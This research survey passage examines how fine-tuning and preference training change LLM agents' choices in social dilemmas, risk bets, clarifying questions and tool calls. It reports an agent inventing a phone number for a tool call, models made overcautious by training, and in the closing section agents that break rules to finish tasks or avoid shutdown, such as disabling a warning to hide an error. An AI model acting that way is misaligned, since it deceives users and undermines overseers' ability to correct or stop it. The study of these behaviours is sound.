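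The lower entropy appeared to hurt learning. After GRPO, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with reasoning and 83.6% when trained without reasoning. With SFT alone, success was 39.7% with reasoning and 19.9% without. Zhang and Zhang combined the two approaches by having the agent act before reasoning in the first part of training and reason before acting in the second. This achieved 83% success, compared with 73% for ordinary GRPO and 75% when tokens were sampled more randomly throughout training.

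## How does preference training change choices in repeated games and under risk?

In repeated games where private gain conflicts with the group's benefit, fine-tuned models cooperate less than their base models, especially when they can see a long record of past play. Most of this drop appears after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then has a smaller effect on cooperation, raising it in some model families and lowering it in others. Fine-tuning can also make models more reluctant to take financial risks or to act in moral dilemmas, but the main experiments on those effects did not isolate the effect of preference training.

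### A public-goods game

Rock Paper Scissors rewards random play, while a public-goods game tests whether players keep up an arrangement that benefits all of them. Three players each receive one point per round and either keep it or put it into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.8 and splits it equally among all three players, including anyone who put nothing in, so each contributed point returns 0.6 points to every player. The table shows what one player earns.

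| Player's choice | Neither partner contributes | One partner contributes | Both partners contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Keeping the point earns 0.4 more in every column, so a player who cares only about the current round keeps it. If all three players keep theirs, each earns 1.0 instead of the 1.8 each would earn if all cooperated.

Repeating the game can make contributing the better choice. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and both partners contribute until someone keeps a point, after which they never contribute again. A player who always contributes can expect 180 points in total. A player who always keeps the point earns 2.2 points in the first round and 1.0 in each later one, for an expected total of about 101. But if the partners never contribute, keeping the point is best in every round.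 A good decision therefore depends on how the partners will respond, which a player must judge mainly from past rounds.

### How CoopShift compared training stages

In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a later "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The aligned checkpoints were trained with DPO in four families (Olmo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3) and with RLHF in two (InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade). The seventh, from DeepSeekMath, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is not preference training.

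The models played the public-goods game and six other social dilemmas:

- In the common-pool resource game, players choose how much to take from a shared resource, and each unit earns less as the total taken rises.
- In the donation game, a player can pay a cost to give each of the others a benefit.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to give everyone a benefit, but every volunteer pays a cost.
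- In the assurance game, joining a project pays more than staying out, but only if enough others join.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money that two trustees can then return or keep.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense.

Liu and colleagues varied the costs and rewards to create 84 payoff settings. In each setting, copies of one checkpoint played one another in five runs of 200 rounds. The researchers told the model that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked it to maximize its long-run payoff. The model wrote a rationale and then chose an action. It could see the last two rounds in one condition and the last forty in the other.

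### Longer histories reduced cooperation

A "memory curse" is a fall in cooperation when agents can see more past rounds. The table shows how cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty. The results are averages over six games and leave out the traveler's dilemma, which has more than two options.

| Family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
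| Olmo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

The average decline grew by 6.9 points between the base and SFT checkpoints, and by another 2.8 points between the SFT and aligned checkpoints (2.6 without DeepSeekMath). Seven families are too few to establish that the later stage increases the decline on average, since the 95% interval for its effect runs from a decline about 7 points larger to one about 1 point smaller.

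The effect also varies by model family. RLHF nearly doubled the decline in Nemotron-Cascade, and DPO more than doubled it in Tülu 3, but DPO made it smaller in Olmo 3. The choice of algorithm can't explain why Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 differ.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of task, in which a model comments on something like a bad cake and honesty can conflict with kindness. They trained two models on two preference datasets with either DPO or PPO, and tracked how each model balanced honesty against kindness. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model again appeared to matter a great deal, with a larger effect than the dataset or the algorithm.

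Liu and colleagues suggest that the memory curse could come from a feedback loop, in which a model that withdraws after a partner defects gives that partner a reason to withdraw too. A defection soon drops out of the prompt when only two rounds are visible, but stays in view for up to a fifth of the game when forty are. Giving even slightly less than one's partners can also add up. If all players contributed at 98% of the rate they saw in the previous round, contributions would fall from 100% to 36% after 50 rounds. In experiments with people, contributing a little less than others similarly helps to drive cooperation down.

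### Cooperation and group earnings

With forty visible rounds, the fine-tuned checkpoints also cooperated less overall. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices at the cheapest and most expensive settings of two games.

| Stage | Public goods: 0.8 returned per point | Public goods: 0.4 returned per point | Volunteer: cost is 12.5% of benefit | Volunteer: cost is 87.5% of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
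| Base | 59.8 | 57.2 | 80.6 | 70.2 |
| SFT | 43.2 | 33.7 | 51.9 | 42.3 |
| Aligned | 42.2 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 33.8 |

Lower contributions always reduce the group's earnings in the public-goods game. In the three-player example, a player who contributes loses 0.4 points and the two partners gain 1.2 between them, so the group gains 0.8. When each point returned 0.6 to every player, base models contributed 58.6% of the time, and models from both fine-tuned stages did so about 39% of the time. At those rates, players in the example would average 1.47 points per round before fine-tuning and 1.31 after it.

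SFT and aligned checkpoints had nearly equal average contribution rates, but some model families changed greatly, and in opposite directions. Zephyr's rate rose from 54% after SFT to 89% after DPO, while DeepSeekMath's fell from 36% to 4% after its training on mathematics. Among the six families that actually had preference training, contributions rose by about four points on average, so preference training did not make models less generous overall in this game.

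The base models' averages also call for caution. Three of the seven base models contributed about 99% of the time at every payoff setting, but a model that ignored the payoffs and always picked the same answer label would get the same score. Two others contributed less than 20% of the time on average, and one of these, the base model for Nemotron-Cascade, became much more cooperative after SFT.

In the volunteer's dilemma, less cooperation can help the group, because a second volunteer gives up points without adding any benefit. If three players decide independently at the average rates in the table, and each player gains 4 points when anyone volunteers, the best rate depends on how much a volunteer gives up. When a volunteer gives up 3.5 points, base models would earn 1.44 points per player, SFT models 1.75 and aligned models 1.66. Base models would earn the least because they would often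 have more than one volunteer. When a volunteer gives up only 0.5 points, base models would earn the most, with 3.57 points against 3.30 for SFT models and 3.14 for aligned models.

### One decision or two hundred rounds

Many evaluations of economic behavior test a model on a single decision. Liu and colleagues did the same, using prompts that didn't mention past or future rounds. The table shows how much more often the aligned checkpoint cooperated than the SFT checkpoint, in percentage points.

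| Game | Single decision | 200 rounds, forty visible |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

In three games, the aligned models looked more cooperative in a single decision and less cooperative in repeated play. The volunteer's dilemma was the only game in which the difference had the same direction in all seven model families. In the other games, the families varied so much that the averages do not reliably predict how any particular model behaves. Still, a developer who tested only single decisions could misjudge how an agent will behave over a long interaction.

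This is clearest in Nemotron-Cascade, because Liu and colleagues tracked it through every stage of training. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices across the six games, with slightly different payoffs.

| After this stage | Single decision | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| RLHF | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
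| Instruction-following RL | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics RL | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| Code RL | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 |
| Software-engineering RL | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 |

RLHF raised cooperation by 12 points in single decisions but lowered it by 7 points when the model saw a long history of play. The next stage, which rewarded the model for following instructions, raised long-history cooperation by more than 7 points. By the end of training, the model cooperated about as often as its base model when it could see forty rounds, but extending its history lowered its cooperation by 10 points, compared with 6 for the base model.

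### The same history for every checkpoint

In self-play, changing a checkpoint also changes its partners and therefore the history it sees. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues gave different checkpoints the same history and asked each for one decision. They told the checkpoints either that the round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another.

In the common-pool game, telling models to expect more rounds made them take less from the resource. Restraint rose by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 in aligned models, as one would expect if each stage of training made models give more weight to future consequences. In the public-goods game, however, the same instruction raised contributions by 2.5 points after SFT and lowered them by 3.9 in aligned models. Both of these changes are small compared with the differences between model families.

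Another test either showed models the records of real public-goods games or hid them. When the game might continue, showing the record lowered contributions from 58% to 42% in SFT models and from 63% to 41% in aligned models. In a final round, it lowered them from 52% to 36% in SFT models and from 47% to 35% in aligned models.

In the final round, keeping the point earns more whatever the partners did before, so a player who cared only about points would ignore the record and contribute nothing. The models instead contributed often, but less after seeing the record. This looks more like a learned response to past behavior than a calculation of future gains. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, so part of the effect could come from prompt length.

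### Worse decisions or a sharper response to incentives?

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models respond more to payoffs. As the return on a contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fitted decline in contributions was 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 after SFT and 10.5 in aligned models. Again, SFT accounts for nearly all of the change. Contributing less when the return is lower is sensible, so a base model that contributes 99% of the time whatever the return is not a good standard for comparison.

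But the prompt asked the models to maximize their long-run payoff, and on average the fine-tuned groups earned less than the base models in both the public-goods and donation games. Sustained cooperation would have earned every player more points. The groups therefore did poorly, but this doesn't prove that each choice was wrong at the time, because keeping the point is the best reply to partners who have permanently stopped contributing. To test individual decisions, researchers would have to pair each checkpoint with partners whose strategies are fixed and known, and measure how many points it earns.

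Cooperation and sensitivity to payoffs can also change independently. When instruction-following training made Nemotron-Cascade more cooperative, its response to changing payoffs fell from 12.6 points to 0.8 across the five games in which all players have the same options.

Models can also err in the other direction. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf agents cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded too little to incentives. To correct this, they used SFT on strategies that are optimal for a stated set of economic preferences. Like the bandit experiments in which SFT taught a model to explore, this approach tries to control an agent's choices through the content of the examples.

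### Investment and risk

An agent must also decide how much risk to accept when no other player is involved. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* They then asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would bet, with equal chances of doubling the stake and losing it.

The average investment fell from $6.98 before this training to $1.82 after it. Training on only one of the three qualities had a smaller effect. The model trained only on harmlessness invested exactly $5 every time, and the one trained only on helpfulness averaged $4.98.

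This bet gains nothing on average, so investing less reflects a preference rather than a mistake. In a second, more realistic task, the models used past returns and their variability to divide money between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index and ten-year US government bonds. Given figures from recessions, the original model put 43% into stocks and the fine-tuned one 4%. With figures from other periods, the shares were 54% and 35%. In the betting task, the fine-tuned model remained the most cautious even when prompted to seek risk.

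The same researchers also had the models read transcripts of earnings calls and predict changes in the companies' capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. After training on all three qualities, the average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001, and the predictions no longer reliably tracked later spending. Training on just one quality improved the predictions. The scale assigned zero both to "no change" and to answers that the text contained no relevant information, so the near-zero average doesn't necessarily indicate pessimism.

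In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a later version of the study, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) compared 50 models on five measures of risk-taking. Models with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to be more cautious. To test whether the training caused this, they fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

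In this version, investing less lowers the agent's expected gain. The agent has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its stake and a 67% chance of losing it, so each dollar invested earns 15.5 cents on average. An agent that invests $2 instead of $7 gives up about 78 cents of expected gain. Whether that is too cautious depends on the user, who may be unable to afford the likely loss.

These experiments show that a small amount of ethical fine-tuning can change choices unrelated to ethics. They don't show what preference training does, because Ouyang, Yun and Zheng used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The dataset pairs good replies with bad ones, but the models learned by imitation rather than by comparing the two. The training set was also tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of pairs in a pipeline such as Olmo 3's, most of which don't concern harm. All the tasks were single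 decisions, so they don't test whether an agent takes more or less risk after a loss.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models tested were risk-neutral rather than strongly cautious, meaning they evaluated gambles by average payoff alone.

### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models chose inaction more often than people did. The tendency to prefer inaction even when acting would have better consequences is called omission bias.

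Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, confirmed the omission bias and found that most models also favored the answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call and when asked whether they should stay on it.

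Asking both whether to act and whether to refrain separates a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model says "no" to acting 80% of the time and "no" to refraining 60% of the time. It acts in 20% of cases under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average is 40%, a mild preference for inaction, and the 40-point gap comes entirely from the wording.

In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the models also showed both biases, while the human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

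Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. They concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Meta's chat training included both SFT and DPO, so this comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

In the study, models gave decisions and advice in text, without tools or consequences. An agent with the same biases might leave a task unfinished because of how a question about the next step was worded. But a bias toward inaction could be useful where actions are hard to undo. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that developers could decide whether to keep a bias based on how well it works in practice. The bias toward answering "no" is harder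 to defend, since it changes the decision even when the situation is the same.

### The chess comparison

Early chess results seemed to show that chat training harms strategic play. In September 2023, users discovered that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, played as well as a competent club player. OpenAI's chat models of the time played worse. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of models against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

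Chat training was one possible explanation. Another was that OpenAI had included more or better chess games in its pretraining data, which could explain why other companies' models also did badly. The prompt format may have mattered too, because a completion model can continue a written record of a game. Dynomight later got better play from OpenAI's chat models by showing them examples and having them repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one, so some of their skill had evidently survived chat training. OpenAI had also tuned the completion model to follow instructions, so the comparison did not isolate preference training. All of these models are now several generations old.

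## How does preference training change when an agent calls a tool, asks or stops?

At each step, an agent can call a tool, answer from memory, ask the user or stop. Preference labels on single replies tend to rank a confident answer above a clarifying question, so training on them can make an agent guess when it should ask. Preference training can improve these decisions if each training pair contrasts a good choice with a bad one. There is less evidence that ordinary preference training causes needless tool calls, invented calls or excessive initiative. Needless and invented calls can also increase during reinforcement learning on task success, which uses no preferences.

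### What a rater of single replies can see

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table on Friday "for the usual group". The agent could look up earlier bookings, assume the group has four people, ask how many are coming, or report that it can't make the booking. A rater who reads only the agent's next message will probably prefer a confirmed table for four to a question, even if six people turn up.

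| Option | What a rater of single replies tends to reward | Likely error in a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | A well-supported answer, however many calls it took | Needless calls that use up time and context |
| Answer from memory | A direct answer without hedging | An unchecked mistake that later steps build on |
| Ask the user | Usually little, because a question leaves the request unfinished | A guess, followed by many steps on the wrong task |
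| Stop | A closing message that reports success | Stopping too early, or pressing on with a task the agent should decline |

Experiments support the table's entries on how raters view direct answers and questions. The entries on calling a tool and stopping are inferences from what a rater can see.

### Answering from memory

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all of the tested reward models ranked a wrong answer higher when it sounded certain than when it expressed uncertainty. A reward model that can judge an answer should rank the certain-sounding version lower. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

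*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar bias in human ratings. Raters disliked hedges such as "I think", though they did not favor emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while their base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that labeling instructions may reverse the bias against hedges.

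A hedge can be useful to an agent because it stays in the context. After writing "this price may be out of date", a model has a reason to check the price before paying. Training that removes such hedges could lead to the loss in the earlier two-action example, where the agent answered immediately instead of looking something up. Neither study tested whether hedging affects tool calls.

### Asking the user

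To track how a model's use of questions changes during training, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. Each checkpoint wrote the supporter's next message in emotional-support conversations between people. The researchers measured how well the model's choice to clarify, follow up or acknowledge matched what the human supporter had done at that point.

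SFT did not measurably change this agreement. Agreement declined steadily during DPO, and its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions. The share of messages with a follow-up question went from 20% to 16%, a difference within the margin of error. For people, the share was 28%. Clarifying questions made up less than 1% of messages after either stage, so that share had little room to fall.

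The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. DPO on these pairs therefore made questions slightly less likely, whether or not they were useful.

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognize that a request is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, now several generations old, on 1,000 questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them. But when the task was to answer them, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

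These figures overstate the gap, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and prompting models for an answer may discourage them from asking questions. But adding retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. This could be a problem for agents, whose contexts fill with search results that may answer the wrong version of the question. Su and Cardie blame training rewards, but they did not compare models before and after preference training.

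### Labels that wait for the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed the labels instead of the algorithm in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. In their "double-turn" method, each user answers the model's clarifying question, sees its next reply, and only then judges whether the exchange succeeded.

Suppose five people ask when the next football match is. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. A model that assumes American football satisfies three of them. If it instead asks which sport they mean and then answers correctly for four of the five, the method favors asking, because that satisfies four people rather than three. A rater who means American football and sees only the first reply would choose the direct answer. In a tie, the method favors the direct answer, so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

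The experiments used simulated users and 1,960 factual test questions. Zhang and colleagues first used SFT to teach three models to ask questions. For each prompt, they generated several candidate questions and ranked the same candidates in different ways for DPO. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and another from how often the final answer matched what each user wanted. The table shows F1, which is higher when a model gives the answers users expected and lower when it gives others.

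| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| SFT and DPO, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| SFT and DPO, match with final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on labels based on the final answers scored 4 to 6 points higher than training on single-turn labels in every model. Some of this gain may come from hints, because the simulated user knew the right answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still give other useful details. Scores also rose on unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify.

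The models in the table always asked a question, so the scores measure how good the questions were. When Zhang and colleagues let models choose between asking and answering, the trained models asked 56% to 61% of the time and scored 3 to 4 points higher than models that always answered directly. The Llama 2 model's choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected from random choice. It was better at recognizing when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

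### Rewards from simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply $m$, they simulated how the conversation might continue and averaged the results:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{history},\, m,\, \text{future})\big]$$

$R^*$ combines task success with a model's rating of the interaction and subtracts a penalty for length. A language model played the user. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead was a good compromise between performance and computation.

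In one example, scoring replies by simulated future turns changed which reply was preferred. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the code immediately, but the code also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asked about such choices first. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the first contained wrong code and the second contained none. The reward based on simulated future turns scored the question clearly higher.

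DPO on these rewards raised the share of programming solutions that passed their tests from 9.3% to 13.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. The model also wrote less per conversation. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. Each participant had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so the study doesn't show whether people want to be asked questions in a short task.

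The model also asked more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, Wu and colleagues measured how often models asked about ambiguous questions and answered clear ones:

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Answers when clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

If an unnecessary clarifying question and a wrong guess are equally harmful, CollabLLM makes better choices than the original Llama model only when at least a third of the questions it receives are ambiguous. For an agent, one error is usually more harmful than the other. An unnecessary question may delay the work until the user returns, while a wrong guess at the start of a software project can waste hours.

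Later methods are meant to make agents more selective in their questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for obtaining the missing fact. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to question a simulated user before a coding agent began its work. The coding agent then performed 88% as well as it did with complete instructions. GPT-5's questions worked equally well, but the smaller model asked 41% fewer.

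A model rewarded for the whole conversation can still ask too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested ArCHer, a multi-turn reinforcement learning method, on tasks where a model had to work out which object a user meant. When three questions were necessary, the model asked the right number only 34% of the time, compared with 67% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It mostly erred by answering too early, usually one question short.

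### Calling tools too often

An agent can also gather more information than it needs. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. Even on school problems they could usually solve without it, the models called it an average of 0.93 times per problem. Average accuracy on these problems fell by 3 to 14 points, depending on the type of model. The drop probably overstates the harm, because the researchers classed problems as easy when a model had done well on them without tools. Some of those results were luck and would not recur if the model tried again.

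Zeng and colleagues used DPO to reduce tool calls. They ran 1,024 attempts per problem and paired correct solutions to the same problem. The preferred solution made few calls (for example, zero or one), and the rejected solution made many. Calls fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning to use the interpreter. The next table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in parentheses.

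| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 (2.2) | 43.3 (1.9) | 26.7 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 89.6 (1.6) | 33.3 (1.4) | 33.3 (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3 (2.5) | 50.0 (3.1) | 36.7 (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B with DPO | 94.2 (0.5) | 53.3 (1.2) | 43.3 (2.5) |

Accuracy improved in five of the six comparisons. Qwen3-8B solved three fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a drop of 10 points, but two more on AIME 2025, so its results on competition problems are inconclusive. The gains on GSM8K are more reliable because it has 1,319 problems. They show that preference training can reduce tool calls without lowering accuracy, at least on school mathematics.

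Ordinary preference training may not have caused the overuse. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer, and tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. When the reward doesn't penalize calls, even a tiny increase in the chance of success justifies another one.

They then subtracted 0.05 points per tool call from the reward for a correct answer, which was 1 point. A wrong answer scored −1. Under this reward, a model that succeeds 90% of the time without a tool should make a call only if that raises its chance of success above 92.3%. The penalty cut calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem in a 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in a 32B model, while average accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most.

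These results may not carry over to search engines or databases, where a model can't derive a missing fact by thinking longer. Some models also made too few calls on problems they could hardly ever solve alone, and a preference for fewer calls would make that error worse. The benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) separates unnecessary calls from missed ones by including tasks that models can mostly solve without tools and tasks that they almost never can.

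### Training the choice itself

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how models choose among four options: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that they can't help. Each of the 3,652 test questions requires outside information, so any direct answer is made up. To create cases where the model should ask, the researchers removed a detail that the tool needs. For cases where it should decline, they wrote a related question that the tool can't answer. For example, an agent with access to student records might get a question about grades that its tool can't answer.

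When2Call compares three ways of training Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models: ordinary tool-use SFT, SFT that included When2Call examples, and ordinary SFT followed by reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a method related to DPO. Half of the RPO pairs contrasted the right option with a wrong one. The other half contrasted a correct tool call with a damaged version, so that the model would not become too reluctant to call tools.

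| Model and training | Right option | Calls a tool when none exists | Correct calls (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary SFT | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| 4B, RPO | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 8B, ordinary SFT | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, RPO | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

SFT improved the models' ability to choose the right option nearly as much as RPO did, so most of the improvement came from the new examples. But SFT also made the models too cautious, and they made fewer correct calls on BFCL. RPO avoided this loss in the 8B model and reduced it in the 4B model. RPO's advantage over SFT in choosing the right option was larger when the models wrote their own replies instead of selecting from prepared ones. RPO's data also included the damaged calls and more cases that needed a tool, so the comparison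 doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences.

Ross and colleagues add that a later round of helpfulness training makes the excessive caution worse, but they give no figures. If they are right, helpfulness training does not always make agents more eager to act.

Reinforcement learning that rewards the decision directly has since achieved higher scores. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such training raised the When2Call score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.4% to 80.8%. The score reached 72.5% when training left out the reward for classifying the situation correctly, and 79.0% when it left out the reward for a correct final answer.

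### Invented calls

When2Call tests one decision at a time. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning on task success became better at whole tasks while inventing more tool calls.

They first looked for the cause in Qwen3-8B. When a request lacked a required value, the model noted this in its reasoning in 95% of cases but asked for the value in only 65%. In one example, it concluded that it should ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with a made-up one. Like the bandit agents that calculated the best arm and then chose another, the model sometimes did not act on its own reasoning.

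StateAlign therefore trains on pairs of nearly identical situations that require different actions. Lu and colleagues edited recorded tool-use trajectories to create five kinds of situation, in which the agent should

- make the call, because it has everything it needs;
- ask the user for a missing value;
- retrieve a missing value with another tool;
- decline, because no suitable tool exists;
- stop, because the task is already complete.

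The agent earns a reward for completing a short interaction correctly, with less reward for delays and unnecessary calls. A second signal compares each token $y_t$ of the agent's output under the actual situation $h$ and its paired situation $\tilde{h}$:

$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid h) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \tilde{h})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model that is also given an example of the right course of action for each situation. Lu and colleagues limit $r_t$ to between −1 and 1. Suppose the user has not given a phone number, but the paired situation includes one. If the words "I need to ask" have a probability of 20% in the actual situation and 10% in the paired one, they score 0.69, and training makes them more likely. Words that assume the number is known score below zero. This signal can correct bad reasoning even when every attempt succeeds and earns the same outcome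 reward.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. LoopTool and AWM are earlier reinforcement learning methods. The last two columns show how often the model called a tool when it had none and when it had only an irrelevant one.

| Training | Multi-turn accuracy (BFCL) | When2Call | Calls with no tool | Calls an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
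| AWM | 46.6 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| LoopTool | 53.1 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 28.4 |
| StateAlign data, single-step reward | 51.9 | 71.7 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
| StateAlign data, interaction reward only | 53.0 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
| Complete StateAlign | 55.2 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 25.0 |

Training on the interaction reward alone raised multi-turn accuracy by about 7 points in each of three Qwen3 sizes, but also raised the rate of calls with no tool by 2 to 5 points. Adding the paired signal reversed that increase. Training on the same data with a simpler, single-step reward reduced these calls just as much in the 8B model, so much of the benefit may come from the constructed situations. The complete method still had the highest accuracy.

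Even after StateAlign, Qwen3-8B called a nonexistent tool in more than half of the tests designed to provoke such calls. The method worked far better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell from 72.6% to 15.7%. None of these experiments involved preference training, so a finished agent's calls to nonexistent tools are not evidence that preference training caused them.

### Stopping too early

An agent also has to decide whether to stop after an error. In one BFCL task, a tool returned an error because a car's engine would not start until the doors were locked. Qwen3-8B without StateAlign training reported the failure and asked whether to lock the doors. The StateAlign model locked them, pressed the brake pedal when the next error required it, and started the engine. The user's request already implied these extra steps, though a rater might reasonably prefer that the agent ask first.

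Lu and colleagues counted how often a model responded to its first tool error without making another call and then failed the task. This happened in 11.6% of turns with errors before training and 2.7% after StateAlign. Training an agent to ask more often could raise this rate unless the agent also learns which problems it can solve by itself.

### Excessive initiative

An agent that refuses to give up can also do harm. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that break ethical rules to complete a task or avoid being shut down. The study tested ten finished models in 16 scenarios from programming, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, running each scenario 25 times. The agent had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and one tool of each kind ended the run. A harmful action might disable a warning to hide an error.

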